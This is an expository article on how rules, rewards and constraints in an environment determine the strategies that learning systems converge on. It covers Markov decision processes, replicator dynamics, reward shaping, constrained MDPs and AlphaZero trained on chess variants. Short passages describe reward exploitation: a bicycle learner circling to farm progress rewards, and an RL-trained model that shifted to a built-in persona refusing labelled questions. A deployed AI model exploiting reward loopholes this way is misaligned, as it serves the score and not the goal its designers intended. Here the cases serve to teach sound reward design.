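# How the Rules of an Environment Shape the Strategies That Learning Systems Settle On

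## Learners, environments and strategies

Systems that learn by trial and selection, such as evolving populations and AI models trained by reinforcement, tend towards whatever behaviour is rewarded under the rules of their environment. A *learner* is any system whose behaviour changes according to how well it has done. Its *environment* is everything that determines what it can do, what follows from its actions, and what earns a reward. Much of what looks like ingenuity or stubbornness in a learner comes from its environment.

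Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave a well-known statement of this idea in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, stops, and sets off again. Drawn on paper without a label, its path could pass for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or for a student's search for a proof in geometry. In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon attributes the path's complexity to the surface of the beach and describes the ant itself as quite simple. Another small creature with a home in the same place might well follow a very similar path.

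Simon offered this as a hypothesis to test, and he hedged it when he extended it to people. He confined the claim to thinking and counted a person's memory as part of the environment, which is a large concession because memory holds most of what someone knows. To predict the ant's path, an observer needs to know the beach, the ant's goal and something about its limits. The ant is heading home, and an ant looking for food would take a different path across the same sand. The ant also sees only a little way ahead, so it is easily trapped in a long detour.

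### The parts of an environment

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, usually describe an environment as a *Markov decision process*. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, gives the standard definition, which has these parts:

- A set of states, the situations in which the learner can find itself, with a probability for each of being the starting one.
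- A set of actions, the moves open to the learner.
- A transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once the learner has taken a given action in a given state.
- A reward rule, which attaches a number to each such step.
- A discount factor, written γ (gamma), which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. When a language model writes an answer, for example, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The reward often comes only at the end, from a *grader* (a program, model or person that scores the output).

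A *constraint* is a rule of the environment that forbids, limits or penalises some behaviour, and it can change any of these parts. A ban removes an action, a danger changes the transition rule so that some actions are likely to end badly, and a penalty lowers a reward.

What the learner collects over time is the *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

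Here G is the return, r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late counts for about 0.35. With γ at 0.5, it counts for about 0.001, so a learner gains almost nothing by working towards it.

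Garrido-Merchán works through a small example, a corridor of three cells. A step to the left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the learner where it stands. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1, after which nothing more happens; nothing else pays, and γ is 0.9. Suppose that the learner always steps right, and write V for its expected return from the middle cell. With probability 0.8 it collects 1 at once. With probability 0.2 it stays put and faces the same prospect one step later, which is worth 0.9V. So

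V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V

and V comes to 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell, which is lower because the prize is a step further off. If γ drops to 0.5, the value of the left-hand cell falls to about 0.395, although the corridor and the prize are as they were.

### Strategies and convergence

A *strategy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "always step right." In reinforcement learning, it is called a policy. A strategy may involve chance, such as stepping right nine times in ten. When the learner sees only part of the state, as a card player does, its strategy has to rely on what it has seen and done so far.

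An *optimal strategy* is one with the highest expected return under the given rules. In the corridor, it is to step right everywhere; a learner that always steps left collects no reward. As Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, anyone who knows the transition and reward rules can calculate such a strategy directly, without a learner. The optimal strategy is in this sense a fact about the environment, and two learners built quite differently face the same one in the same corridor. This is the exact version of Simon's point about the beach. It applies only to learners with the same available actions and the same reward, so Simon's proviso about goals applies here too.

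A learner *converges* when it settles on a strategy that further learning no longer changes much. Some methods have been proven to converge to an optimal strategy. Bloembergen and colleagues cite such a proof for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state. The proof requires the learner to try every action in every state often enough, and to make smaller and smaller adjustments. Learners in practice seldom meet these conditions in full, and they may settle on a worse strategy.

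### How selection shifts a population

The simplest account of how behaviour moves towards what pays comes from evolutionary game theory, which applies the mathematics of games to populations. Imagine a large population of several types, each with its own fixed strategy. A type's *fitness*, W, measures how well it reproduces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the rule for one generation: a type with share p of the population has, in the next generation, the share

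p′ = p × W / W̄

where W̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. When the changes per generation are small, the rule turns into a differential equation, the *replicator equation*, which Taylor and Jonker put forward in 1978. Many authors write it without the division by the average, as Garrido-Merchán does:

dp/dt = p × (W − W̄)

A type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average, and shrinks if its fitness is below average. Dividing by W̄ changes the speed by the same factor for every type and doesn't affect the direction.

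Suppose type A makes up 0.2 of the population and has fitness 3, while type B makes up 0.8 and has fitness 2. The average fitness is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. In the next generation, A's share is 0.2 × 3/2.2, about 0.273, and B's is 0.8 × 2/2.2, about 0.727. After four generations A is in the majority, and after ten it makes up about 94% of the population. A's growth slows towards the end because A is then most of the population, so the average fitness is close to A's own.

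The equation only reweights types that are already present, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero, however fit it would have been. New types have to come from mutation or some other source. The fitness values can also change. If they depend on what other learners do, every change in the mix changes W, and the population may or may not reach an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no learner gains by changing its own alone.

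### The same movement in a single learner

A reinforcement learner can go through much the same motion without any population, if the share of a type becomes the probability of an action. *Policy-gradient* methods work out which small change in the learner's adjustable numbers would raise its expected return, and make that change. The core of the idea is that actions which did better than average become likelier. In the simplest case the learner keeps one number per action, a preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities. The derivation in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that each preference then changes in proportion to

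(probability of the action) × (value of the action − average value)

which has the same form as the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

The policy gradient resembles the population rule closely but not exactly. Suppose A and B from the earlier example are actions with rewards of 3 and 2, chosen with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The preference for A rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the preference for B falls by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the probability of A rises from 0.2 to about 0.256, against 0.273 in the population. The gap is much wider, in relative terms, for rare actions. If A starts at 0.01, the population rule raises it to about 0.015 in one step, but the policy gradient raises it only to about 0.0102. The action's probability scales the policy gradient's update twice, first in the change of preference and again when the preferences turn back into probabilities.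 A variant called the natural policy gradient removes the extra factor, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that its update matches a standard step-by-step form of the replicator equation when each action has its own preference.

An older result links the two processes more closely. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) studies a learning rule from psychology. After an action yields a payoff u between 0 and 1, the learner raises that action's probability p by α × u × (1 − p), where α is a small step size, and scales down the other probabilities so that the total stays 1. The rule doesn't use average payoffs, so any action with a positive payoff becomes more likely after the learner takes it, even if it is the worse action.

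The average payoff still appears in the expected change in p, the probability of taking A. Suppose A pays 0.9, B pays 0.6, p is 0.2 and α is 0.1. With probability 0.2 the learner takes A, and p rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. With probability 0.8 it takes B, and p falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012. The expected change is therefore 0.2 × 0.072 − 0.8 × 0.012 = 0.0048. The replicator equation gives the same result using the average payoff of 0.66, since 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.66) = 0.0048.

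As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the luck of individual trials averages out. As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, the learner's path converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time. The theorem doesn't cover the very long run, and it applies to only one family of rules. In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions for the match and find that when these fail, there is a second effect called probability matching, a tendency to choose each option about as often as it is rewarded instead of always choosing the better one. Step size also matters. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three step-by-step models whose limit is the replicator equation and find that they can behave drastically differently even in games with two players and two actions.

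### Differences between evolution and training

The mathematics supports treating natural selection and reinforcement learning as relatives, but it leaves out some things that matter for AI systems.

Natural selection acts on a population, whose members can keep their strategies for life while the share of each strategy changes. Reinforcement learning instead acts on one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that produce all of its behavior. An update that makes an action more likely in one situation may therefore change what the model does in situations that had no part in the update. The replicator equation has no equivalent effect, because it describes changes in the shares of types that themselves stay the same.

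Fitness also differs from reward in that nobody designed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how the biologist R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why so many species have about as many males as females. He measured fitness in expected grandchildren. The rarer sex does better by this measure, so the ratio settles at equal numbers. Nobody set grandchildren as a goal for these species, so the measure has no purpose it could fail to serve. A reward is a number that somebody designed, usually to stand in for something harder to measure, and it can misrepresent that thing.

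The starting point also matters. Before reinforcement learning, language models go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and they come out of it already able to behave in many different ways. Reinforcement can do little to strengthen a behaviour that the model almost never shows, because that behaviour will almost never be rewarded. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small example that makes the effect of the starting point easy to see. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered properly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model by reinforcement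 on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The original model had already scored about 0.65, so the reinforcement seems to have taught it little about the questions. It mostly changed which of two existing strategies the model used. Barzdukas and colleagues had deliberately built those strategies into the model, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like this one.

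They also prove a result about an idealised version in which gradient ascent adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of strategies. Strategies that earn less than the best die out, as in the replicator equation. Two equally fit types keep their relative shares permanently under the replicator equation, but under the plain policy gradient the one that starts ahead pulls further ahead, because of the same extra factor of probability that holds back rare actions. So when two strategies earn the same in training, the reward cannot determine which one a language model ends up with, but what the model learned in pretraining may.

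## How a change of rules moves the best strategy

Calculating an optimal strategy from the rules of an environment relies on a single equation. The same equation can be used to work out which rule changes will alter that strategy.

### The Bellman equation

Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any strategy can collect from state s onwards. The *Bellman optimality equation*, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

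V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability, under the transition rule, that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor. The bracket adds the reward to the discounted value of s′, and the sum Σ averages this total over every possible next state, weighted by probability. This average is the *action value* of a in s, written Q(s, a). In every state, an optimal strategy takes an action with the highest Q.

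A ban removes actions from the set that the maximum is taken over, a danger changes the transition probabilities P, a fine or a bonus changes the reward R, and a change in discounting changes γ. All of these affect the optimal strategy by changing the action values, and the strategy changes only if a different action then has the highest value. A new rule can therefore change every value in an environment without changing what an optimal learner does.

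Because V appears on both sides, the equation gives the value of a state only in terms of other values. If the process has a last step, we can start there and work backwards. If it has none and γ is below 1, we can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution, as Xu (2025) explains in *The Policy Cliff*.

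### Two routes past a cliff

Suppose an agent can walk to a goal by either of two routes. The short route takes 4 steps along the edge of a cliff, and the long route takes 8 steps over safe ground. Each step gives a reward of −1. On each cliff step, the agent falls with probability p, which adds a further −50 and ends the trip. Both routes always end, so rewards don't need to be discounted (γ can be 1). The risk here comes from the environment, but a learner that tries random moves can create a similar risk itself.

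It is easier to count costs than negative rewards, so the best strategy is now the one with the lowest expected cost. Let C₁ be the expected cost with one cliff step left, C₂ the cost with two left, and so on. Each cliff step costs 1 plus 50p on average, and with probability 1 − p the agent survives to face the rest. With p at 2%, that gives

C₁ = 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2

C₂ = 2 + 0.98 × 2 = 3.96

C₃ = 2 + 0.98 × 3.96 = 5.88

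C₄ = 2 + 0.98 × 5.88 = 7.76

For any p above zero, the same steps lead to the formula

C₄ = (1 − (1 − p)⁴) × (1/p + 50)

The first factor is the chance of falling on the route. Dividing it by p gives the expected number of steps, which is slightly below 4 because a fall ends the trip early.

| p | Chance of a fall on the short route | Expected cost, short route | Cost, long route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
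| 1% | 3.9% | 5.91 | 8 | short |
| 2% | 7.8% | 7.76 | 8 | short |
| 5% | 18.5% | 12.98 | 8 | long |

The two routes are equally good when p is about 2.1%. The short route is better when p is lower, and the long route is better when p is higher. Only the transition rule changes between rows of the table. The rewards stay the same, at −1 for each step and a further −50 for a fall.

The agent is minimising the same penalties at a cliff where p is 2% and at one where p is 5%, though its change of route might make it look more cautious at the second. A larger penalty for falling would produce the same change. At p = 2%, the long route becomes the better one once that penalty rises from 50 to more than about 53. Someone who saw only the agent's route couldn't tell whether p or the penalty had changed.

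### Smooth values and sudden switches

As p rises from zero to about 2.1%, the lowest achievable cost climbs steadily from 4 to 8, and then it stays at 8. But the best strategy switches abruptly at that threshold, from always taking the short route to always taking the long one. Between p = 2.1% and p = 2.2%, the lowest achievable cost rises only from 7.95 to 8, while the average trip under the best strategy lengthens from 3.9 steps to 8 and the chance of a fall drops from 8.1% to zero.

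Xu proves that this pattern is general. If no reward changes by more than ε, no action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, a change of up to 0.1 in the rewards moves the action values by at most 1 when γ is 0.9, and by at most 10 when γ is 0.99. Action values can therefore change sharply with the rewards in a process with a long future, but they still change continuously.

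The choice of action has no such guarantee. Suppose two actions tie for best in some state. Xu raises the value of one by a tiny amount and works back through the Bellman equation to find rewards that would produce exactly these values. The new rewards differ from the old ones by less than twice that amount, yet the raised action is now the only best one. A learner that had settled on the other action would have to switch completely. Splitting the choice evenly between tied actions doesn't help, because the learner would still have to move entirely to one action as soon as the tie broke.

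Xu varies the rewards and holds the transition rule fixed, and the cliff example does the reverse. In both, the expected cost of each route varies continuously with p, and the best route switches where the two costs cross.

Xu also shows that a small enough change can remove actions from the set of best ones but can't bring in an action that was clearly worse. Jumps therefore happen between strategies with nearly equal returns, so a learner on the wrong side of a switch loses little. At p = 2.2%, an agent that still takes the short route gets an average return only 0.13 below the best possible. This also makes the return a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. A designer who monitored only the average return would hardly notice the switch at the cliff, but counting falls would reveal it at once.

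According to Xu, near-ties are common when the learner is a language model, because many texts can answer the same question equally well. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound derivation earns no more than a faulty one that reaches the right answer. A small extra reward for length or format can then determine which one earns more. Xu interprets several earlier findings about language models as jumps of this kind. But the proofs concern optimal strategies, which a trained model may not have reached, so the interpretation needs to be checked case by case.

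Designers can make the switch more gradual by rewarding the learner for being unpredictable. In each state, they add a bonus to the reward equal to a number α times the *entropy* of the strategy there, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The optimal strategy then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the action values Q now include future bonuses. If the walking agent's only choice is which route to take, and α is 1, it takes the short route 89% of the time at p = 1%, 56% at p = 2% and 0.7% at p = 5%. Between p = 2.1% and p = 2.2%, where the optimal strategy without the bonus switched routes, the share now falls from 51% to 47%.

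Xu proves that with such a bonus, a small change in rewards can produce only a correspondingly small change in the strategy, and a larger α tightens this limit. But the bonus also makes the agent sometimes choose the worse route. At p = 1%, it takes the long way on 11% of its trips, which raises its average cost from 5.91 to 6.14.

### Changes that leave the best strategy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the optimal strategy. It multiplies all the action values by that number too, so their order stays the same, just as converting prices from pounds to pence does not change their order.

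The multiplication has to cover every reward and penalty, though. If the penalty for a step rises from 1 to 2 while a fall still adds 50, the switch between the routes moves from about 2.1% to about 4.6%, because time now matters more relative to safety. If there is an entropy bonus, α has to be multiplied by the same factor as the rewards. Multiplying the rewards by ten while α stays fixed has the same effect on the strategy as cutting α to a tenth, which makes the learner's choices less random.

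Adding the same constant c to every reward doesn't change the best strategy in a process that never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every strategy. In a trip with an end, the total bonus depends on how long the trip lasts, so the best strategy can change. At p = 2%, the short route takes 3.88 steps on average and the long route takes 8. A bonus of 0.1 per step brings their average returns to −7.38 and −7.2, so the long route becomes the best one, although nobody meant to reward safety. With a bonus above 1, the net reward for each step is positive, so an agent that can move back and forth on safe ground does best by never arriving.

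Extra rewards for progress can go wrong in a similar way. In a much-cited 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a few states in a row. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. The learner can repeat the trip without limit and, in the long run, collect more than the 100 points at the goal.

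### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's designers were *shaping* the reward, which means adding extra rewards in training to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough measure of how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the learner then receives the extra reward

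F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ at 1, this is simply the rise in potential. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. Discounting doesn't change this, because both terms for each intermediate state are multiplied by the same power of γ. If the process ends in a state with potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The same is true of a process that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The extra return therefore depends only on where the learner started, which it can't change. On the bicycle, a move forward would earn 3 and a move back would lose 3, so riding in a circle would gain nothing.

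Klassen gives the proof in terms of the Bellman equation. If one subtracts Φ(s) from both sides and regroups the terms, the result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. The new action values are therefore

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. The identity holds for any strategy, including the optimal one, so a strategy that was nearly optimal before shaping is still within the same margin of optimal afterward.

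In the cliff example with p at 2%, suppose a cell's potential is −2 times the number of steps left on its route, with the start counted as four steps away. The start then has a potential of −8, and the goal has a potential of zero. Each of the four steps on the short route earns 2, for a total of 8. The first step on the long route loses 6, because it leads to a cell with seven steps left and a potential of −14. The other seven steps earn 2 each, so the total is again 8. Because both routes gain the same amount, the short route keeps its small advantage of 0.24.

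A fall also ends the trip, so the state after a fall must have potential zero too. An agent that falls on its third step therefore receives 4 in shaping at that moment, on top of the 4 it has already collected. This may look to a designer like a reward for falling, but the guarantee depends on including it. Without it, the short route earns only 7.61 in shaping on average, against 8 for the long route, which erases the short route's small advantage and makes the long route best.

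Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can lead to a worse strategy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the transition rule. Other bonuses can still be harmless in practice. At the cliff with p at 2%, a bonus of 0.01 per step is not potential-based, but the short route stays best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal strategies of a given task.

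Shaping of this kind doesn't change which strategy is best, but it changes how the learner reaches it. A learner such as Q-learning starts with an estimate of each action's value. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding the potential to these initial estimates leads to the same updates throughout learning as giving the shaping rewards. A potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. Klassen points out that the ideal guess would be V itself, because every state would then have a best value of zero and little would be left to learn. Designers don't know V before learning starts, so they approximate it. In one of the 1999 experiments, a move on a grid succeeded with probability 0.8, so the designers estimated the number of steps still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that estimate as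 the potential.

A poorly chosen potential can slow learning, even though it doesn't change the optimal strategy. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore proposes using the learner's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to supply one.

### Constraints as prices

Many rules limit a quantity without penalizing its use below the limit. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds such limits to an ordinary Markov decision process. It tracks one or more quantities besides the main cost, and the task is to find the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that keep each quantity's expected total under its cap. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) describe a radio transmitter that delivers messages with the least delay when it always uses full power, because each attempt is then more likely to succeed. The designer wants little delay but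 has to respect caps on both average and peak power.

Suppose the walking agent may fall on at most 5% of its trips. At p = 1%, the short route leads to a fall on 3.9% of trips, so the agent takes it as before. The cap is *slack*, meaning that removing it would change nothing. At p = 2%, the short route leads to a fall on 7.8% of trips, which exceeds the cap, so the cap is *binding*. The agent could always take the long route, but that is more cautious than the cap requires. It does better by choosing at random before each trip and taking the short route 64% of the time, since 0.64 × 7.8% ≈ 5%. The average cost is then 7.85, compared with 7.76 for always taking the short route and 8 for always taking the long one.

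Economists call the implied price of a binding cap its *shadow price*. At p = 2%, each trip that the agent switches from the long route to the short one saves 0.237 in cost and adds 0.0776 falls. The shadow price is therefore 0.237 / 0.0776, or about 3.05 per fall, and the cap has the same effect as adding that amount to the cost of every fall. Loosening the cap from 5% to 6% would save 3.05 × 0.01, or about 0.03 per trip. Adding the shadow price raises the cost of a fall to 53.05, at which the two routes cost the same. This is why the long route overtook the short one earlier, when the cost of a fall rose above 53.

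| p | Best strategy without the cap | Best strategy with the cap | Implied price per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | short route | short route | 0 |
| 1.5% | short route | short route on 85% of trips | 19.70 |
| 2% | short route | short route on 64% of trips | 3.05 |
| 5% | long route | long route | 0 |

The cap changes the agent's strategy only when p is between about 1.3% and 2.1%. Below this range, the short route is safe enough to meet the cap. Above it, the agent would avoid the cliff even without the cap, so the cap is not why the agent never falls at p = 5%. The implied penalty is highest at the bottom of the range, where the short route has just become too dangerous for the cap but still saves the most.

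The standard way to find such prices is the *Lagrangian* approach, which removes the cap and charges the learner λ for each unit above it, with a refund of λ for each unit below. For any λ of zero or more, the lowest cost with this charge is no higher than the lowest cost under the cap, because a strategy that respects the cap pays no net charge. The method chooses the λ that makes this lowest cost as high as possible. At the cliff with p at 2%, that λ is 3.05, and the lowest cost is 8 − 3.05 × 0.05, or about 7.85, the same as under the cap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that there is no *duality gap* for processes with total expected costs, meaning that the best value in the problem of choosing prices equals the best value in the problem of choosing a strategy.

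A penalty for falling and a limit on falls are still different rules for a learner. With an added penalty of exactly 3.05, the two routes tie, so taking the short one 64% of the time is no better than any other mix. If the penalty is slightly lower, the agent always takes the short route and falls on 7.8% of its trips, and if it is slightly higher, the agent never takes that route. No fixed penalty makes a 5% rate of falls the only best outcome, so a designer who replaces a limit with a penalty should expect either too many falls or none at all.

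Without caps, a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal strategy that involves no randomness. The number of caps limits how much randomness is needed, whatever the size of the environment. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove that, under mild conditions, a process with J caps has an optimal strategy that mixes at most J + 1 non-random strategies. The agent at the cliff has one cap and mixes two. An older paper, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, shows that for long-run averages in processes with finitely many states and actions, a learner with K caps never needs to randomise in more than K states, so with one cap it could act predictably in all but one of a million states.

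Caps on averages can also undermine the reasoning behind the Bellman equation, which relies on Bellman's principle of optimality. This principle holds that, whatever state a learner has reached, the rest of an optimal strategy is the best way to continue from there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when the caps apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal strategy may violate this principle. The coin toss at the cliff illustrates how this can happen. Once the toss has favoured the short route, the agent faces a 7.8% chance of a fall, which is over the limit for the trip ahead taken alone. Continuing is acceptable only because the toss came out the other way on other trips. The paper also notes that the problem disappears when the caps have to hold along each actual course of events, not just on average.

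With caps, values do not always change smoothly either. Suppose a landslide closes the long route and the 5% cap stays in force. While p is below about 1.3%, the agent can still use the short route, at an expected cost of at most 6.42. When p is higher, no strategy satisfies the cap, so the problem has no solution. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, give conditions under which the best value and the best strategy stay stable when costs, transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

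## An experiment that changed only the rules: nine variants of chess

Unlike the cliff problem, chess has far too many positions for the best strategy to be worked out with a few lines of arithmetic. Finding out how a rule change affects good play therefore requires training a learner under each set of rules and comparing the results. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, using a DeepMind system that had already mastered chess, Go and shogi without studying human games. They trained AlphaZero on classical chess and on nine variants, each with one main rule change. One of the researchers, former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the games it produced.

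### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, called the *prior*, and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *tree search*, in which it follows many continuations, starting with moves that have a high prior, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. These evaluations determine which continuations it explores next. It then plays the move that the search has visited most.

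AlphaZero learns by *self-play*, playing both sides of each game. Training adjusts the network so that the prior better matches the search's choices and the estimate better matches the game's result. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games to learn from. Because both sides improve together, the process tends towards an equilibrium.

Each of the ten versions started from random network weights and trained for 1 million steps with the same settings. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 in every version. For each set of rules, the researchers generated 10,000 fast games, at one second per move, and 1,000 slower games, at one minute per move. AlphaZero tends to play the same moves from the same starting position, so they chose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring moves that the search had visited often.

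Two of the changed rules concern castling and stalemate. *Castling* moves the king towards a corner and puts a rook beside it in a single turn, usually to shelter the king behind pawns. *Stalemate* occurs when the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check, and it normally counts as a draw. The table gives results from the fast games, and White's score counts a draw as half a win.

| Variant | Changed rule | White's score | Queen's value in pawns |
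|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | none | 51.8% | 9.50 |
| No-castling | players may never castle | 53.3% | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | players may castle only from move 11 | 51.0% | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | pawns may never advance two squares | 51.6% | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | forcing stalemate wins the game | 53.0% | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 7.12 |
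| Semi-torpedo | pawns may advance two squares from their first two rows | 53.6% | 8.30 |
| Pawn-back | pawns may step back one square | 51.1% | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | pawns may step sideways one square | 52.8% | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 9.42 |

### Stronger pawns and different openings

To estimate the value of each piece, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the fast games:

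predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens)

Each count is the number of pieces of one type that a player has minus the opponent's number, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The fit finds the weights w that best predict how the games ended. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. For classical chess, the method gives 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn.

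The queen moves the same way in all ten games. Its value in pawns falls in Torpedo and Pawn-sideways mainly because the pawn is stronger, and the other pieces lose value too. In Pawn-sideways, a knight is worth 1.8 pawns, a bishop 1.98 and a rook 2.99. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn's worth of material in classical chess but gains 0.2 pawns in Pawn-sideways. AlphaZero often makes such trades there, so changing the rule for pawns also changed how it uses knights.

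Openings change as well. AlphaZero's prior for the first move d4, which advances the pawn in front of White's queen two squares, is 38% in classical chess and 66% in Torpedo. In Pawn one square, d4 is illegal as a first move, and the prior puts 60% on four one-square pawn moves that together get only 13% in classical chess.

If White opens with e4, a two-square advance of the pawn in front of the king, the classical version of AlphaZero strongly prefers to reply with the Berlin Defence, a solid system in which White normally castles on move four. Banning castling makes that line impossible, and AlphaZero no longer favours any single defence as strongly. Tomašev and colleagues measured how widely the prior spreads over the 20 single moves that follow e4 and converted the result into a number of equally likely continuations. Classical chess has about 20 billion of these, and No-castling has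 about 810 billion, roughly forty times as many.

Pawn one square is a more extreme case of the same effect. It has fewer legal moves than any other variant, but by this measure it has about 32,000 times as many plausible openings as classical chess. Slow pawns make immediate threats rarer, so fewer moves force a particular reply.

### Measuring the distance between two games

To compare the openings of two variants as a whole, the study uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Let p(s) be the probability of an opening s under one variant's prior, and q(s) its probability under another's. The divergence is

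D = average of [log p(s) − log q(s)], over openings s drawn from p

The divergence is zero if the two priors are identical, and it grows as typical openings of the p variant become less likely under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If we consider only White's choice between d4 and all other first moves, the divergence from classical chess to Torpedo is 0.38 × log(0.38/0.66) + 0.62 × log(0.62/0.34), or about 0.16 nats. Differences at later moves add to this, and the divergence for whole openings is 11.89 nats.

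The divergence from classical chess is 2.59 for Stalemate=win and 24.23 for Pawn-sideways. On a geometric average, a classical opening is therefore about 13 times less likely under the Stalemate=win prior than under the classical one, and about 33 billion times less likely under the Pawn-sideways prior. Each rule can be stated in one sentence, so a rule's effect can't be judged from its length.

How often a rule changes the best move is a better guide to how much it changes play. Stalemate becomes possible only near the end of a game, and a player who knows the new rule can steer away from it long before then. Pawns are on the board from the start, and in Pawn-sideways, sideways pawn moves make up 11.4% of all moves in the fast games. Self-capture adds many legal moves, but they make up only 0.7% of the moves AlphaZero plays, and the divergence is a modest 5.24.

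Counting how often players use a new move can understate its effect. In Torpedo, the new double steps make up only 2.4% of moves, but Kramnik noticed that both sides arrange their pawns to block or punish them. The threat of a double step therefore shapes play even in games where few occur.

The divergence is infinite if p allows a move that is illegal under q, because q(s) is then zero for some openings. Tomašev and colleagues therefore drew openings from classical chess when a variant adds moves, and from the variant when it removes them. No-castling (13.19) and Pawn one square (20.28) remove moves, so their figures are harder to compare with the rest.

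### Predictions that failed

Tomašev and colleagues give two plausible guesses about how a ban on castling would affect play. Kings would be more exposed, which might encourage attacks, but players might also become more cautious because an attacker's own king would be exposed too. Both arguments are sound, but we can't tell from them which effect is larger. In AlphaZero's games, the ban led to fewer draws and a higher score for White, and Kramnik often saw both sides attacking at once.

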